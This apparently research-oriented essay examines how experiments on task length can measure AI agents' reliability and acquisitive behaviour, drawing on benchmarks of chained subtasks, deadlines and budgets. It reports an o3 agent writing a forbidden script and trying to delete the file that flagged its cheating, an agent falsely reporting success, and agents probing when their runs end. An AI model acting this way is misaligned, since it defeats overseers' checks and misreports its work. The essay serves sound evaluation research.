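A mistake in the running sum affects only the conversation, while a mistake in office work also ends up in files and forms. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 repetitive desktop tasks, such as entering a pile of receipts into an expense report or grading a set of exam papers. Each task has some preparation, a series of similar subtasks and a closing phase, and takes roughly 50 to 200 steps. Adding receipts makes the task longer, much as adding words does in the running sum.

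The best agent, GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer control, completed 51% of the subtasks but only 12% of the whole tasks. People completed about 80% of both. They would have completed far fewer whole tasks if subtasks succeeded or failed independently, since someone with an 80% chance on each of five receipts would get all five right only 33% of the time. Successes therefore clustered in some tasks and failures in others, either because some tasks were easier throughout or because one mistake affected several subtasks.

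Wu and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. An amount entered in the wrong field can displace a later entry, and a wrong amount for any receipt also makes the summary wrong. Adding items to a chain that ends in a summary therefore lengthens the task in two ways, because the summary also has to cover more items. Agents may also stop too soon. In one insurance task, GPT-5.4 entered two of the five supporting documents, went on to the closing email and never sent it. The agent's realised length was short, and it failed at steps that a chain of only receipts or documents would not contain.

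Giving each subtask to a fresh agent does not make the subtasks independent again when they share a form, because each agent inherits the form as earlier agents left it. When Wu and colleagues tried this with an agent based on GPT-5, its success rate on subtasks fell from 25% to 16%. In one run, the agent handling the fifth receipt deleted files that had been uploaded correctly, looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The next agent, which had no record of this, found a form that already looked complete, uploaded its receipt and reported success.

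Splitting works much better when errors do not reach the next agent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the solution takes just over a million moves. A separate agent handled each step, voting corrected errors as they arose, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake. This is good evidence that a long chain can be reliable. But each agent had only a short task, so the result provides little evidence about how an agent behaves during a long one.

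The shared environment also complicates the injected-error experiment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze 319 runs after an agent had saved a wrong value, then let other models take over. When they edited the history to show the agent saving the correct value but left the wrong one in the environment, the models got 44% of the next few items right, compared with 50% when the history was left alone. When they kept the error in the history and added a note giving the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. Correcting the history is enough in the running sum, because the total exists nowhere else, but with an expense form the experimenter would have to correct the form as well.

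### Learning and automation

Agents may sometimes get better at repetitive work within a single run, as people usually do with practice. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, but only 48% of later errors of a different type. Learning may explain the gap, but some types of error may also be easier to recover from every time.

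An example of the repeated subtask can help. When Wu and colleagues gave the GPT-5 agent a human demonstration of a small part of the work, its success rate on subtasks rose from 25% to 41%. An agent that handles its first few receipts correctly might provide itself with a similar example. Later steps could then become easier or harder depending on how the first few went. These effects could cancel out in an average over all runs, so it is worth plotting accuracy by position separately for runs with and without an early error.

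Automation is a greater threat to the design. An agent that can write code may process the first few invoices individually and then write a script for the rest. The number of steps required would then hardly increase with the number of invoices. The hundred-invoice job might even take fewer steps than the ten-invoice one if the agent writes a script only for the larger job.

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's first successful run on a computer task into a small program. When the same kind of task comes up again, the system runs the program, checking the screen before each action and calling the agent back if something looks wrong. Successful replays were 8.5 to 13 times faster and did not use the language model for individual steps. The system reuses programs across separate runs, but an agent that can write scripts could shorten repeated subtasks within a single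 run in a similar way.

Forbidding scripts may not stop an agent from writing one. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova et al., 2025) describes an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model that was told to solve an eight-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle by hand, without programming. It had 20 steps and could submit 25 moves at a time, so the 255 moves would have fitted into 11 submissions. The agent instead wrote a short program that generated the whole solution. When the game detected this and blocked further play, the agent tried to delete the file that marked it as having cheated.

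This example shows that repetitive work can give an agent a reason to avoid the steps the experimenter meant to count. But it was a single prize-winning entry in a contest for examples of misbehavior, and its prompt also told the agent to save time and computing power. It doesn't show how often agents break such a rule, or whether they break it more often in longer chains.

Releasing each invoice only after the agent has finished the previous one prevents it from processing them all at once. The experimenter can still tell it at the start how many there will be. Removing the tools for running code is more reliable, provided they are removed from the short version too. If scripts remain available, the experimenter should decide in advance how to count them. A script saves more work in a longer job, so a sensible agent will write one more often there. Using a permitted tool this way is ordinary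 efficiency, and counting it as power-seeking would make almost any competent agent appear to seek more power in longer tasks.

### Adding something to gather

The running sum gives the model no credits, accounts or permissions to acquire, so a lack of acquisitive actions at any length would not be evidence about its disposition. The closest thing to a resource is room for calculation. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B sometimes wrote out its working in the space reserved for the answer, although the instructions forbade extra text. This broke a rule, but it would not count as an acquisitive action, because the extra room helped with the current sum and gave the model nothing to keep for later.

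The prompt also doesn't mention how many turns there will be. A model at turn 5 of a 10-turn run has the same information as at turn 5 of a 100-turn run, so it cannot adjust its approach to the run's length. The test can therefore measure how a long history affects a model, but not how expecting a long task does.

The experimenter can easily fill both gaps by stating the number of subtasks at the start and offering the agent something useful, such as the pool of computing time from the earlier example. Identical steps help here because the pool saves the same amount on each one, which makes its total value easy to calculate. The saving shouldn't depend on the agent's accuracy, because a tool such as a calculator that prevented errors would be worth more per step in a long chain if self-conditioning made the later steps less reliable.

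The timing of the offer matters even more, because growing context, a changing total, earlier errors and learning can affect the agent only after it has started work. If the offer comes before the first step, the two versions of the task differ only in the number of subtasks the agent expects. A difference in how often agents accept would then be good evidence that they respond to the expected amount of work, as long as the credits are equally sufficient in both versions. It would not show whether they want the pool for anything beyond the savings.

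Offers made during the task need to be compared at the same position in short and long jobs. After five invoices, agents with ten or a hundred to process have done the same amount of work and differ mainly in how much remains. The ninetieth invoice has no counterpart in the short job, so if agents begin to acquire more only at that point, the cause could be the length of the history, the errors in it or the growing number of failures they have met. Chaining alone does not show which.

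## Adding follow-on stages

An experimenter can also lengthen the invoice job by adding new kinds of work, such as writing to suppliers about mismatches and preparing a payment schedule. The original ten invoices stay the same however much work follows them, so the experimenter can compare agents on that same work. But the later stages are a different kind of work, and they may be harder than the invoices or need other tools.

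How much changes besides length depends on how the new work connects to the old. An independent stage, such as sorting an unrelated mailbox, uses nothing from the invoices. A dependent stage uses earlier results. For example, the letters to suppliers can be right only if the agent found the right mismatches. The experimenter can also insert steps into the original job, such as making the agent confirm that an account is open before it records each result. This changes the original work, so the short and long versions no longer share an identical first part.

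Benchmark designers tend to prefer stages that depend on each other. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) builds long computer tasks by passing the output of one task into the input of another, and it rejects any combination in which independent components make up more than 25%. This suits tests of whether an agent can manage a connected workflow. An experimenter who wants to change only length has a reason to prefer independent stages, because dependence adds another way for early errors to cause later ones.

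### HORIZON's two kinds of extension

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues present HORIZON, a benchmark that uses both appended and inserted work to lengthen tasks. They measure required length, which they call the intrinsic horizon (H*). For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an H* of 8.

Breadth extension joins k separate tasks into one:

H* = H*₁ + H*₂ + … + H*ₖ + ε

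The last term, ε, is coordination overhead, the extra actions an agent needs to manage several goals at once that aren't part of any individual task. For instance, after stacking some cubes, a robot may have to check that it did not knock over a nearby cylinder. Before it moves on to a sphere, it may have to check that the stack is still standing.

Depth extension adds steps that even an optimal agent cannot skip. Skippable steps would lengthen the instructions without increasing the number of steps the task requires. Each level adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filtering operations to a database task.

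Wang and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in 3,132 runs and used a language model to classify the failures. The table combines their results with the extension methods they list on the project's website.

| Domain | Extension | Levels | Success, all levels | Planning errors among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Breadth | 1–4 | 24.1% | 74.9% |
| Operating system | Depth | 1–8 | 40.3% | 36.7% |
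| Database | Depth | 1–8 | 36.9% | 79.3% |
| Robot arms | Breadth | 1–5 | 42.2% | 94.9% |

Success fell as tasks got longer in every domain. It collapsed earliest on web tasks and held up until later levels on operating-system and database tasks. On the robot-arm tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate dropped from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7%. Claude's dropped from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. The robot results come from only 135 runs, but the drop is much steeper than compounding alone would produce. Five independent subtasks, each with a 93% success rate, would all succeed about 70% of the time.

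This is partly because the agent in the robot tasks wrote its whole plan before the simulator ran it, so it could not see the result of one action before choosing the next. In one failed plan, the right arm picked up a cube, then tried to grasp a second while still holding the first. An agent that has to pick up only one cube never needs to remember whether its gripper is free. A longer task here also meant a longer plan in a single reply, not a longer interaction, so it's unsurprising that almost all the failures were planning errors.

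A web agent also had trouble coordinating two errands that are each simple alone. It had to open a shop's video games page and report the total of its latest cancelled order. It found the total, $365.42, but put off reporting it until it had visited the video games page again, and it reached its 60-step limit without answering. If the experimenter adds an errand without raising the limit, the agent also has fewer steps for each one.

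Inserted checks make planning harder for a different reason. A permission check can succeed or fail, and the agent needs a plan for both cases. Ten such checks have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, and the agent does not know in advance that they will all succeed. Wang and colleagues control length through what they call compositional depth, the number of nested sub-goals or decision points along a path through the task. A purely sequential task has a depth of 1 no matter how many steps it contains, so raising the depth makes a task more complicated as well as longer.

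Permission checks are an especially bad choice of added step for studying acquisitive actions. An invoice agent that has to check its access before every entry may find that it lacks access and ask for wider permissions. The short version has no checks, so it would not prompt this request. If agents then sought more access in the long version, the checks alone could explain the difference, regardless of task length. Copying the invoice date into a log would add a step without adding a decision or raising the subject of access.

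The choice of starting tasks can also exaggerate the effect of length. For the web and operating-system domains, Wang and colleagues kept tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. This removes impossible tasks but keeps some that the model solved by luck. Suppose a model solves each of two tasks 70% of the time and happens to solve both in the baseline run. It would complete the pair only 49% of the time, even if joining them made neither one harder. The right comparison is with fresh runs of the short tasks rather than the baseline run, where selection guarantees a perfect score.

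### When later stages depend on earlier ones

A stage can depend on an earlier one without becoming harder. *R-Horizon* (2025) links mathematics problems while leaving each almost unchanged. Suppose the answer to the first problem is 12 and the second problem contains the number 7. The linked version replaces the 7 with X and adds that X is the first answer minus 5. A model that solved the first problem correctly then has to do one subtraction and solve the original second problem.

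The model answers the whole chain in a single reply, and a chain counts as solved only if every answer is right. The natural comparison is the product baseline, the success rate predicted by multiplying the stages' separate success rates. The table gives results on problems from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its baselines are approximate because they raise the average success rate for one problem to the fifth power.

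| Model and problems | One problem | Five problems, product baseline | Five problems, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |

Qwen3-235B came close to the baseline on chains of 2024 problems but fell far below it on chains of 2025 problems, although the chains had the same number of problems and the model did about equally well on single problems from either year. The number of stages therefore can't explain the shortfall by itself. Few errors came from the linking calculations. Models spent more of their reasoning on the early problems and often stopped partway through the chain. They also had the same 64,000-token limit for five problems as for one, so longer chains left fewer tokens per problem.

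*h1* (2025) offers another explanation, that long chains need skills that single problems do not test, such as keeping track of intermediate values. If so, even exact single-problem success rates would not predict how a model does on the chain. This hypothesis motivated a training method, and the R-Horizon results are consistent with it, but also with the simpler explanation that models ran short of tokens.

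In longer workflows, an error can stay hidden until the end when later stages depend on earlier ones. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) describes a nine-stage investment task in which an agent first converts a client's mandate into a structured form and later builds a portfolio from it. The agent's form was plausible but used the wrong format, so the next stage could not find the limits on positions and risk and dropped them. The monitoring stage then confirmed that the portfolio complied with the weakened mandate. Only the final check, against the original mandate, revealed the breach. The portfolio always respected the mandate when every stage received correct inputs, but never when the stages used the agent's own earlier outputs.

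That case study shows how a formatting mistake can look like misconduct. An experimenter who counted breaches of the mandate would find more in the chained version, even though the agent was no more willing to break rules. The study used only one model and one mandate, so it does not show how common such errors are.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built the 1,050 business tasks in *SkillHorizon* by adding interdependent modules, which reuse earlier results, share resources with other modules or force the agent to revise finished work. The amount of work and the need for coordination therefore grow together. Across five models, the average share of local goals completed fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks to 46.8% on the largest. A reference solution exchanges about 64,000 tokens with its tools on the smallest tasks and about a million on the largest.

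Agents gave up early more often as tasks grew, even though they had tool calls left. Liu and colleagues allowed each task as many calls as the reference solution used, plus half the number it spent on carrying out business operations. The spare calls therefore grew roughly in proportion to the work, which should have made running out less likely on the larger tasks. Among failed runs that ended with a final answer, the share that had completed less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half their calls left rose from 2.4% on the smallest tasks to 54.0% on the largest.

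Stopping early would also distort a count of acquisitive actions. An agent that quits during the second of six stages has no chance to take extra resources in the last four, so it could seem more restrained in long tasks than it is. Memory also differed between the small and large tasks, because the software summarised an agent's history when its input reached 200,000 tokens. This would happen rarely in the smallest tasks and often in the largest.

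### APIFlow-Bench

In contrast to the results so far, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026), in *APIFlow-Bench*, found that agents did better on chains than their performance on the separate stages predicted. They tested agents on jobs that involve sending requests to other software through an API, an interface that lets one program use another.

They generated 13 simulated services, called worlds, each with a sequence of up to 20 subtasks. Every subtask starts with a failed request. In one, a nightly download fails because an access token has expired, and the error message includes the address for renewing it. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and report its value and reference number.

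Wan and colleagues wrote each new subtask to start from the state a successful run had left the world in, and they kept it only if a weaker model could solve it at least three times in ten. Eleven worlds reached the full 20 subtasks, while the other two stopped at 5 and 14 because no acceptable next subtask emerged. This produced 241 single tasks and 226 chains, with one chain in each world for every length from two subtasks up. Nineteen models each attempted every task five times. To pass, an agent had to leave the service in the right state and give the right final answer.

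| Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single tasks | 92.9% |
| 20-subtask chains, nine clean worlds | 74.4% |
| 20-subtask chains, all eleven worlds | 60.9% |
| Product baseline for the nine clean worlds | 41.4% |

The two observed chain figures differ because of chains that no model completed. There were 18 of these across all lengths, and Wan and colleagues flagged them for separate analysis. In each one, the grader checks intermediate steps that the instruction does not mention. The chains are solvable, since a reference solution passes, but Wan and colleagues leave open whether the models failed because of the missing instructions or the difficulty of the work. At 20 subtasks, the flagged chains account for two of the eleven worlds.

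This matters for studying length because all 18 flagged chains have at least ten subtasks. An instruction that condenses more work into one goal can omit more, and the resulting failures would look like an effect of length. Dropping the flagged chains could understate that effect, since some may simply be too hard. It's safer to report figures with and without them, as Wan and colleagues do.

Raising the overall single-task success rate of 92.9% to the twentieth power gives 23%, well below the product baseline of 41.4%. The baseline is higher because Wan and colleagues multiplied the rates separately for each model and world before averaging, and some combinations have almost no failures. Observed success was still 33 percentage points above the baseline. With two subtasks, the predicted and observed rates were both about 84%.

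The chains contain less graded work than their labels suggest, so the results don't show that length does agents no harm, let alone that it helps them. The agent receives one overall goal instead of 20 instructions, and successful runs on the clean 20-subtask chains took a median of only 14 calls. The grader checks the last subtask and the earlier results that later work depends on, but not everything the agent would have had to do in the 20 single tasks. If only four independent subtasks affected the grade, a success rate of 92.9% on each would give 74% for the chain, which matches the observed figure. Four is just an illustration, but selective grading could account for the whole gap.

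Successes within a run may also be correlated. Suppose an agent misunderstands a service in one session out of ten and fails half its subtasks there, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. Its failure rate on single tasks is 5%, so the product baseline for a chain of 20 subtasks is 36%. But the agent would complete about 90% of the chains, because its failures are concentrated in a tenth of the sessions. Beating the baseline in this way shows that failures are not independent, but leaves open whether the agent becomes less reliable over a long run.

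The final subtask also changes with length. A five-subtask chain ends with the fifth subtask in its world and a 20-subtask chain with the twentieth, and the last subtask determines much of the grade. One model, Kimi K2.6, passed 95.2% of the single tasks but 100% of the five-subtask chains. The extra work probably didn't help it, but the fifth subtasks may have been easier than average, or the model may have been lucky in its 65 attempts. A cleaner design would keep the same final subtask and vary how much work comes before it.

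Failures on clean chains were concentrated in two worlds. Of 855 runs with 20 subtasks, 219 failed. In 169 of these, the agent left the service in the correct state but gave a final answer that the grader rejected, for example because it reported a wrong value or left out a field. All but two of these 169 runs came from those two worlds. In the other seven, agents passed about 92% of the 20-subtask chains, almost the same as their overall rate on single tasks. Leaving out the two worst worlds after seeing the results overstates the agents' performance, but the comparison makes a gradual decline at every step look unlikely. Wan and colleagues suggest that a longer chain mainly gives an agent more chances to meet the one stage it can't complete.

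Five attempts at a chain in the same world are likely to fail for the same reason, so the number of worlds limits the conclusions more than the number of runs does. GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of its 20-subtask chains, including the flagged ones, but the 90% confidence interval is 45.5% to 90.9% because there are only eleven worlds. ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, two benchmarks for coding agents, also compare long runs with shorter stages.

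When a later subtask was supposed to depend on an earlier one, Wan and colleagues replayed only the last subtask's solution from the original starting state and required it to fail. If it succeeds, an agent can skip the earlier stages, so chaining them doesn't lengthen the work required. This check would be useful in any experiment with dependent stages.

### Joining tasks that already exist

Writing new stages is slow, so an experimenter may prefer to join tasks of known difficulty from an existing benchmark. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this with OSWorld, a collection of desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. Each OSWorld task has its own saved starting state for the computer and its own test of success.

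Simply running one task after another often breaks them. The second may need a different saved state, and loading it would erase the results of the first. The first may close a program or overwrite a file that the second needs. An instruction that refers to "the document" becomes ambiguous once there are two. Even if the agent does everything right, the second task may change something that the first task's test checks at the end. An experimenter could mistake any of these problems for the agent's failure to handle a longer task.

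Siu and colleagues therefore scored every ordered pair of tasks for compatibility. The order matters because a task that deletes a file can safely follow one that reads it, but not precede it. The scoring rules exclude pairs with different starting states and pairs in which the first task kills a process that the second needs. They also penalise likely interference and reward continuity, for example when one task produces a file that the next one uses. The system then searches for chains of two to four tasks, and a language model checks whether one person could plausibly have asked for all of them. This check rejected only 9 of 389 candidates. Finally, the system validates the chain as a whole, because a task can also interfere with one that comes two or three places later.

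This produced 347 valid chains, and setup or runtime problems caused only 3% of the 320 failures that Siu and colleagues examined. But the filtering changes which tasks appear at each length. When a long chain failed validation, the system removed tasks from the end until the rest was valid, which produced 148 of the accepted chains. The short chains therefore come partly from long chains that failed, so they are not matched short versions of the long chains in the set.

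Completion rates did not fall steadily with length. When GPT-5.5 received all its tasks at once, it completed 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains. Siu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the mix of tasks and do not treat length as a measure of difficulty. An experimenter could improve the comparison by taking only valid four-task chains and using the first two tasks of each as the short version.

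The filtering has another drawback for research on acquisitive behavior. Tasks that delete things or alter the system have fewer safe continuations, so they are somewhat rarer in the final chains. They made up 10 of the 189 tasks used and 16 of the 180 left out. Rules that keep a chain valid may remove some situations in which an agent has real power over its environment.

Siu and colleagues also varied how the agent learned about the tasks. In one condition, a single prompt listed the whole chain. In the other, the agent received each task only after finishing the one before. The tasks and the total number of steps allowed were the same in both conditions.

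| Model | All tasks listed at once | One task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% |

Three of the four models completed more chains when they saw one task at a time than when they saw the full list. Knowing about later tasks may hurt performance, but the conditions also differed in two other ways. Agents that saw the full list could divide their steps freely among the tasks, while agents that saw one task at a time had 75 steps for each. Scoring was also stricter for the full list, because the tests ran at the end, when work on a later task might have undone an earlier result. With one task at a time, each test ran as soon as the agent finished that task.

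### Announcing later stages

An experimenter can give all agents the same first stage, with the same tools and credits, but tell some that the job ends there and others that more stages will follow. The experimenter then compares how often the two groups take acquisitive actions, counting only those in the first stage. The difficulty of the later stages can't directly affect the result, because no agent has reached them yet.

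This removes several of the problems with longer chains, because the agents have done the same amount of work, with equally long histories and the same number of stages where something could fail. Failures could still differ if the announcement changes how agents work, for instance by making them hurry. Comparing only runs with equal numbers of failures would not solve this, since the announcement may have affected which runs those are. A better method is to let an agent process five of ten invoices without any announcement, save the complete state, and continue from two copies of it, so that work and failures are identical up to that point. One copy then learns that more work will follow the tenth invoice, and the other learns that the job ends there.

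The announcement still changes what the agent expects to need. The earlier pool of computing time costs 30 credits and saves 1 per step, so it isn't worth buying with ten steps left, but it is if the agent expects another 90 after those. More purchases after the announcement could therefore just be sensible budgeting.

The announcement may also make the first stage seem more important. If the agent learns that suppliers will be paid according to its figures, it has good reason to spend extra computing time double-checking them. Dependent stages almost unavoidably have this effect, since a mistake in the first stage would spoil the later ones. An independent stage, such as sorting a mailbox, raises the stakes less, but the agent could still infer that its work is part of a larger and more serious project.

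Changing how long the pool lasts and who does the later work would help separate these explanations. In the following design, every agent has ten steps left in the first stage and enough credits to finish it even after paying for the pool. Later stages come with their own credits, and agents keep whatever they save.

| What the agent hears about later work | When its access to the pool ends | Gain from buying access |
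|---|---|---|
| There is none | After the first stage | −20 credits |
| It will do 90 more steps | After all the stages | +70 credits |
| It will do 90 more steps | After the first stage | −20 credits |
| Another agent will do 90 more steps | After the first stage | −20 credits |

If agents buy access only when it lasts through all the stages, they are probably responding to its value for the remaining work. If they also buy it more often when it expires after the first stage, expected savings on later stages cannot be the reason. The version with another agent describes an equally large project in about as many words, but gives the first agent no future work. If purchases are just as common in that version, the size or apparent importance of the project is a likely explanation. If they are more common only when the agent itself will continue, its continued role seems to matter. Experiments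 that threaten to shut down an agent with unfinished tasks vary that role more directly.

The later stages should actually take place after the measurement, at least in most runs. Otherwise the experimenter is deceiving the agent, and a model that suspects the announced work is fictional may behave differently. Running them also lets the experimenter check whether 90 steps was a fair description of the work and whether the agents that bought access got any use out of it.

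## Stating a longer deadline or a larger budget

The invoice agent could receive the same ten invoices with either one day or ten days to process them. Only the stated deadline changes. An experimenter can do this with almost any existing task, without writing new stages or checking that they fit together. But agents may ignore the deadline, and if they do respond, it may be because the task has become easier or their budget larger, rather than because the task is longer.

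### Four kinds of limit

A statement about time or a budget can mean several things, and each gives the agent a different reason to act.

| Kind of limit | Example | What a higher limit gives the agent reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Requested working time | "Work on these invoices for ten hours" | Keep working after the invoices seem finished |
| Latest finishing time | "Finish these invoices within ten hours" | Use slower methods if they help, but stop when the work is done |
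| Enforced cutoff | The software ends the run after ten hours | Attempt longer work, but only if the agent knows about the cutoff |
| Step or token budget | "You have 1,000 tool calls" | Spend more on each invoice, with no need to hurry |

An agent that finishes in an hour and stops has met a ten-hour deadline, but it has not followed an instruction to work for ten hours. Waiting uses up the time before a deadline but does not use up a budget of tool calls, so results for one kind of limit may not apply to another.

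An agent that knows about a cutoff also has a reason to seek more time, which would itself be an acquisitive action. Hiding the cutoff may not remove this problem. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a public investigation of agents that used an external "heartbeat" to probe when their runs, apparently internal to OpenAI, would end.

The same amount of time can also allow very different numbers of steps. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) had models play text-based adventure games and added delays of up to about 50 seconds to each tool call. When waiting for tools takes up nearly all the time, ten minutes allows about 12 calls at 50 seconds each, but nearly 60 at 10 seconds. With no delay, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one on one of the games under short time limits, because it could make more moves. With the longest delay, the larger model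 did best on every game. An experimenter who states a limit in minutes therefore has to keep the speed of the model and its tools the same in both conditions.

### How closely agents follow a requested time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for specified lengths of time on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to research projects. They removed the benchmarks' own time caps and budgets. Each agent attempted each task three times, starting fresh each time with a different requested duration. The durations typically rose by a factor of four, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest was 60 hours.

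The instruction began "Please work on this task for a full", followed by the duration, and asked the agent to complete the task as well as it could over that period. A hidden cutoff ended any run that reached twice the longest duration requested for that task. This cutoff was the same for all three versions of a task, regardless of the stated duration.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the request | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times more | Tasks with the same score at the shortest and longest requests |
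|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times | 64% |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It overran 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Sometimes it checked the time only after it was late. In one run, when asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time and answered after fifteen.

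Fable responded much more to the requested time on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. On one programming contest problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes. It always stopped early, but its running time grew roughly in proportion to the request. An agent that responds little on tasks with a clear end may therefore still respond to requested times on open-ended ones.

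Agents can also fill the time without doing any more of the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified the transcripts of 158 Astra runs. In 14, the agent appeared to finish and then explicitly slept, and in another 74 it spent the last part of the run re-checking earlier work. Re-checking may be useful, but an agent that sleeps for the last hour of a run has no more chances to take an acquisitive action than one that stops an hour earlier.

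Only about a quarter of tasks had higher scores at the longest requested working time than at the shortest, but some of the gains were large. In one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. Each agent attempted each task only once per duration, so differences on a single task may be due to chance. The experiment also used only one wording, which specified a working time without mentioning a deadline.

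### Why pooling tasks exaggerates the response

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured how running time responds to the requested time by fitting a line to the logarithms of the two. A slope of 1 means that doubling the request doubles the running time, and a slope of 0 means that the request makes no difference. Fable's slope was 0.59 when they pooled all the tasks, but 0.24 when they compared only runs of the same task. Over a sixteenfold increase in the request, a slope of 0.59 would imply a running time 5.1 times as long, while a slope of 0.24 gives the 1.9 in the table.

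The pooled figure is too high because harder tasks came with longer requested times, and harder tasks take longer anyway. Pooling can show an apparent response even in an agent that ignores the request. Suppose such an agent always takes 5 minutes on a small task and 80 minutes on a large one. The experimenter requests 1, 4 and 16 minutes for the small task, and 16, 64 and 256 for the large one. The slope within each task is zero, but a line fitted to all six runs on log-log axes has a slope of 0.6, as if a sixteenfold increase in the request had made the agent work 5.3 times longer.

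The same mistake could affect a study of acquisitive actions. If the tasks with longer deadlines also involve more accounts and files, agents will have more to acquire. To avoid this, the experimenter has to run each task with several deadlines and compare runs of the same task, rather than pool all runs by deadline.

The pooled and within-task slopes were closer together for Sol (0.71 and 0.58) and closer still for Astra (0.94 and 0.90). When an agent follows the request closely, the task has little effect on its running time.

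Fable also ran in different software from the other two agents, so Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the software for Fable and Astra on 34 tasks. The swap changed each model's within-task slope by about 0.15, but the gap between the models stayed at about 0.7. The same instruction will therefore probably lengthen some models' runs far more than others'.

### Stating a limit and enforcing it

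A longer limit can change both what an agent expects and how much it can do. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) separates these effects for token budgets. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model tried to repair 136 short Python programs, four times in each of five conditions. The budget in the table is 1,532 tokens, and the uncapped runs had only a hidden safety limit of 40,000.

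| Sentence added to the instructions | Budget enforced | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% |
| Token budget | No | 76.5% |
| None | Yes | 53.5% |
| Neutral sentence | Yes | 60.7% |
| Token budget | Yes | 57.9% |

Enforcing the budget reduced success by 20 percentage points. Stating it without enforcing it had little effect, and those runs averaged 9,281 tokens, about six times the stated budget. When the budget was enforced, a sentence stating it worked no better than a neutral sentence of similar length.

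Adding the neutral sentence raised success by 7 points compared with no sentence. An experimenter who compares a stated deadline with no deadline could mistake such an effect for a response to the deadline. Comparing two deadlines in otherwise identical sentences avoids this problem. Any condition without a deadline needs a neutral sentence instead.

Nabi and colleagues told the model that the task belonged to a batch of automated evaluations. Doing so would be risky in a study of misconduct, because a model that knows it is being evaluated may be less willing to break rules.

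Their results come from small models and very tight budgets, so they don't show that stronger agents ignore budgets too. Ma and colleagues found that ordinary Qwen3 models also responded little to time limits, writing only slightly longer reasoning when they had more time. A model they trained under varying time limits wrote much more. The effect of a stated limit may therefore depend on the limits used during training.

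### Knowing how much is left

An agent may understand a limit at the start and still lose track of it. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) studied this in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. Two copies of a model negotiated a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on several issues, such as salary and start date, and each message used time as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute.

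Negotiating agents in one condition learned the total time only at the start, while those in the other also saw the remaining time at every turn. With two copies of GPT-5.1's chat version, the updates raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents accepted them more often when they saw the remaining time.

The same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was five to nine turns rather than a number of seconds. It could therefore negotiate well enough, and its difficulty was related to clock time. The comparison doesn't isolate time tracking, because long messages also use up a time limit but not a turn limit.

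In a later set of negotiations with three models, Sehgal and colleagues found that reminding agents of the total limit was not a good substitute for telling them how much of it was left. The figures are the shares of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Total limit stated once | Total limit repeated every turn | Remaining time shown every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 47% | 68% |
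| GPT-5.1 chat | 2% | 7% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19% | 16% | 28% |

However, a countdown puts pressure on the agent as well as informing it. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a message that gave no number but said the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency, GPT-5.1 made even more deals. In a study of task length, a countdown would put the agent with the shorter deadline under more visible pressure throughout its run. If that agent took a shortcut, this pressure could be the cause, and an agent without a countdown might not behave the same way.

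Longer deadlines also made agents more likely to accept an offer. The odds of acceptance were 3.4 times higher with a limit of 300 seconds than with 240, and 5.0 times higher with 360, after adjusting for how good the offer was. But longer deadlines also allowed more messages. An average message of 93 words took 37 seconds, so agents had time for about six messages in 240 seconds and nearly ten in 360. Agents may have accepted more offers because they had discussed them for longer.

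The timing of budget updates can also differ between the conditions. The software in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports the remaining budget each time an agent has used another tenth of it and, once nine tenths are gone, tells the agent to finish. With a budget of 20 calls, the agent would get nine updates and the instruction to finish within its first 18 calls. With a budget of 200, it would get none of these messages in its first 18 calls. Sending updates after a fixed number of calls would make the early parts of the two runs more alike.

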